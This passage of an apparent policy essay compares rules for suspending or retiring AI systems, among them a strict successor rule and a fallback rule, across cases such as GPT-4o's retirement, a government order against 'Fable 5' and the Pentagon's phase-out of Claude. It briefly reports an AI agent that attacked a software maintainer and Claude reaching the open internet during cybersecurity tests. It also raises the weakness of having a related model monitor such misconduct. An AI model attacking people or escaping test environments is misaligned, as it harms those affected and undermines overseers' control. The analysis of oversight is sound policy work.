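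From the sixth day, the lapsing suspension has the same effect as the strict rule, so it too is worthwhile only if there are more than 5 mistaken stops for every justified one. The five-day delay is useful only if somebody uses it to find out whether the defect is grave. The suspension should then end or continue based on what they find, because the lack of a replacement plan is not evidence of how grave the defect is.

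### The four versions and the five cases

The table assumes a 30-day limit on suspensions.

| Case | Strict rule | Lapsing suspension | Fallback rule | Notice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT | Allowed if OpenAI judges the successor, doubtful if users do | Allowed, since OpenAI had a replacement plan | Allowed, but businesses that relied on GPT-4o need their own fallback | August 2025 removal breaks the rule, and February 2026 complies if 15 days is enough notice |
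| June 2026 order on Fable 5 | Blocked until the new safeguard is ready, unless Opus 4.8 counts as a successor | Immediate stop, and the model returns before the limit | Immediate stop, with work moving to Opus 4.8 or another company's model | Does not apply |
| Federal phase-out of Claude | Claude stays until each agency has vetted a successor | Immediate stop, which lasts if agencies approve plans by late March | Immediate stop, with prepared fallbacks | Does not apply |
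| Triage system that underrates one group | Faulty ranking continues | Immediate stop, but the ranking may return after 30 days | Immediate stop, and practised nurses take over | Does not apply |
| Misbehaving agent | Agent continues until another passes its tests | Immediate stop, but the agent could resume after 30 days | Immediate stop, and nothing has to replace it | Does not apply |

The strict rule works worst in the triage system and agent cases, where people have good evidence of harm, and best in the civilian agency cases, where a delay would not have endangered anyone.

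The lapsing suspension would not have prevented a gap at the Pentagon, because it requires only an approved plan, which is much easier to produce than a working replacement. Officials could have switched Claude off on 27 February, approved a transition plan in March and left analysts with no model on classified systems for months. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Both a sudden gap in that work and an unnoticed fault in it would have been harmful, so the Pentagon needed a fallback more than a rule about when it could stop using the model.

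The June order is harder to judge because the two sides disagreed about *h*. Anthropic said that the reported technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, known weaknesses. The government feared much more. No version of the rule resolves that disagreement, but an unnecessary stop would have disrupted customers fairly little if they could move to Opus 4.8. That supports stopping first.

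The case of the agent that attacked a software maintainer shows a drafting problem in the lapsing suspension. Nobody wanted another agent to take over the attack, so nobody would have written a replacement plan, and the suspension would have run out. Any rule that lets suspensions expire therefore needs an exception for work that should end rather than be handed over.

Of the cases, the notice rule covers only GPT-4o's retirement, but it suits that case fairly well and would impose little burden. It could be used together with the fallback rule, since the two apply to different stops. OpenAI already offers some customers more than the rule would require. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that administrators can turn on select older models for a limited transition period while their organisations adapt.

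### Who has the authority to stop a military system

The fallback rule lets "anyone with authority" stop a system, so its effect depends on who has that authority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, takes it away from developers whose systems are used in military and intelligence work. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the model was being used.

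Like a successor rule, the memorandum is meant to prevent a gap, but it does so by requiring the government's permission. The government may refuse to let a company withdraw a model even if a good replacement is ready, or agree when there is none. The memorandum also binds only the supplier, not the government. A week after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's order forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for every customer.

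There is a good case for the restriction, because a developer that can switch off a weapon system or an intelligence tool in wartime has enormous power over the government, and commanders need to know that their tools will work. But the developer may be the first to discover a fault, because it hears from other customers who use the same model. If it learned that an update had made the model misread map coordinates, it could warn the military, but the memorandum sets no deadline for a reply. A duty officer with the power to approve a stop within minutes would reduce the danger without letting the developer shut the system down itself.

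Agencies must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that many people read this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. An agency that needs such a company for national security may make an exception for up to a year. The agency's head must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the decision remains with the agency. This resembles the Pentagon's exemption for units with no alternative to Claude, but adds the time limit and the report to the advisers.

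The memorandum's instruction to buy from several suppliers may be its most useful provision for continuity. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. According to Vincent, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. By then about 90% of the classified work had moved. With several models already approved and in use, the Pentagon could drop any one of them without first having to agree on a replacement, if it had tried the others on the same work.

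### Who vets the successor

All four versions require someone to judge a replacement, a plan or a fallback, and most people who know enough to do that have a stake in the outcome.

The developer knows the most about its models, but it may be biased for or against a replacement. If it wants to retire an old model, it gains by judging the successor generously, as a telephone company does. If a regulator wants the model gone, the developer can keep selling it by judging every replacement harshly. By choosing different tests, the same company could call a replacement excellent in January and inadequate in June without telling an outright lie.

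Anthropic had an especially strong interest in bringing Fable 5 back quickly. Bove notes that the company had recently filed for a stock market listing. But an outside body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did test the new safeguard. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose alleged weakness had led it to act. But the public knows their opinion only through Anthropic. The same department was also responsible for both stopping the model and checking the repair, which could tempt it to defend its first decision.

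Deployers have reasons to overstate how well a replacement works. Michael had written the memo justifying the break with Anthropic, and in September he said the move away from its models had "been great." He said military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That official blamed restrictions on the military's unclassified AI platform, such as the inability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves. Neither remark can replace a test of the old and new models on the same intelligence reports.

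An AI model can do some of the checking, but using a model related to the incumbent creates another conflict of interest. After four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for more. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the method works, but Claude was looking for misconduct by Anthropic's own models and might overlook behaviour that it shares. UK AISI, whose test setup had contributed to the July incident, said it intended to have METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, conduct an independent review.

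Three parties could divide the work of vetting a replacement for the triage system. The developer would hand over its test results and known weaknesses, and the hospital would run the replacement on its own past cases. An outside tester with no stake in the sale would settle disputes using criteria published in advance, as the American telephone regulator did in its 2016 test for adequate replacements. Hospitals that use the same system could share most of the cost, since a small clinic could hardly afford the vetting alone and might otherwise accept whatever the developer recommended.

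The tester also has to compare the replacement with the defective system as it works now, because that is the system patients face. The system might have been excellent when the hospital bought it, and a successor could take months to match that original standard, but it can be an improvement well before then. In the example with the grave defect, any replacement that does less than 500 units of harm a day is an improvement, and so is having no system at all.

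### When nobody agrees on a replacement

If a hospital's departments all distrust the triage system but want different successors, who benefits from the disagreement depends on the version of the rule. Under the strict rule, the faulty system stays in use. Under the lapsing suspension, it returns when the suspension expires, so anyone who prefers the old system can win by blocking every replacement plan until then. A single stubborn department could do that, as could a developer that answered the hospital's questions slowly.

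Under the fallback rule, nurses sort patients by hand until the dispute is settled. This is safer, but it still does some harm. At 40 units of harm a day, a 25-day dispute does as much harm as ten days with nothing in place. The hospital might also end up keeping the fallback permanently, though nobody ever judged it fit for that. If the defect turned out to be minor, patients would have been better off if the hospital had kept the old system.

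One remedy is to name in advance a person who must choose if the departments have not agreed by a set date. This person should not come from the developer or the team that bought the old system. In Germany, only the chancellor can end a deadlock by deliberately losing a confidence vote, but a hospital's way out should not depend on the people who want to keep the current system.

### Ways round the rule

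People who find a rule inconvenient will look for acts it does not cover. Officials bound by the strict rule could restrict who may use a model instead of ordering a shutdown, as the Commerce Department did in June. A developer could keep a model formally available but make it slow, expensive or hard to find. Anthropic was not being underhand in this way when it restored Fable 5, but its terms show how much control a developer has short of a shutdown. Several subscription plans included the model for up to half of their weekly usage limits until 7 July, after which customers needed separate credits. A strict rule would have to define when limits on use count as withdrawal.

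Officials could get around a suspension's expiry by imposing a new one the day the old one ends, much as the US Energy Department has kept renewing its orders for the Campbell coal plant. A limit on renewals would address this. Officials could also approve a plan that exists only on paper. To prevent that, the plan could include testing dates, and the suspension could end if the agency missed them without a good reason. But ending the suspension would bring a faulty system back to punish its owner for the delay, and patients would bear the consequences.

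The easiest way to evade the fallback rule is to list a fallback that would not work. A hospital might list an older version of the same model, which could have the same fault, or a rota of nurses who have not sorted patients without software for three years. A company might list Opus 4.8 without checking whether its contracts allow it to send customers' data to that model. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review their controls for every advanced model they use, in case other models faced export restrictions later. An inspector could ask to see the fallback run for one shift, on a day the hospital did not choose. The inspection would inconvenience staff at a well-prepared hospital, but it would do far less harm than discovering during an emergency that the fallback does not work.

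Developers subject to the notice rule could name a replacement that will soon disappear too. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it pointed to two other models. One of them, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI, less than four weeks after GPT-4o did. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to mislead anyone, since most users had already moved to GPT-5.2, but a customer who had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 had to move twice. The rule could require a named replacement to stay available for, say, a year. A developer might also avoid giving notice by describing a commercial retirement as a safety measure. To prevent this, a developer that claims a safety reason should have to tell a regulator what the danger is, and the regulator could check whether the company was still selling the same model to other customers.

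Users can also get around a retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in February 2026 that some people were building their own versions of GPT-4o before it left ChatGPT. Such a version may have been a sensible fallback for someone who needed a familiar tone for creative work, but it could prolong the harm to someone whom the original had made dependent or deluded. ChatGPT's practice of moving sensitive conversations to another model would probably not apply to these homemade versions.
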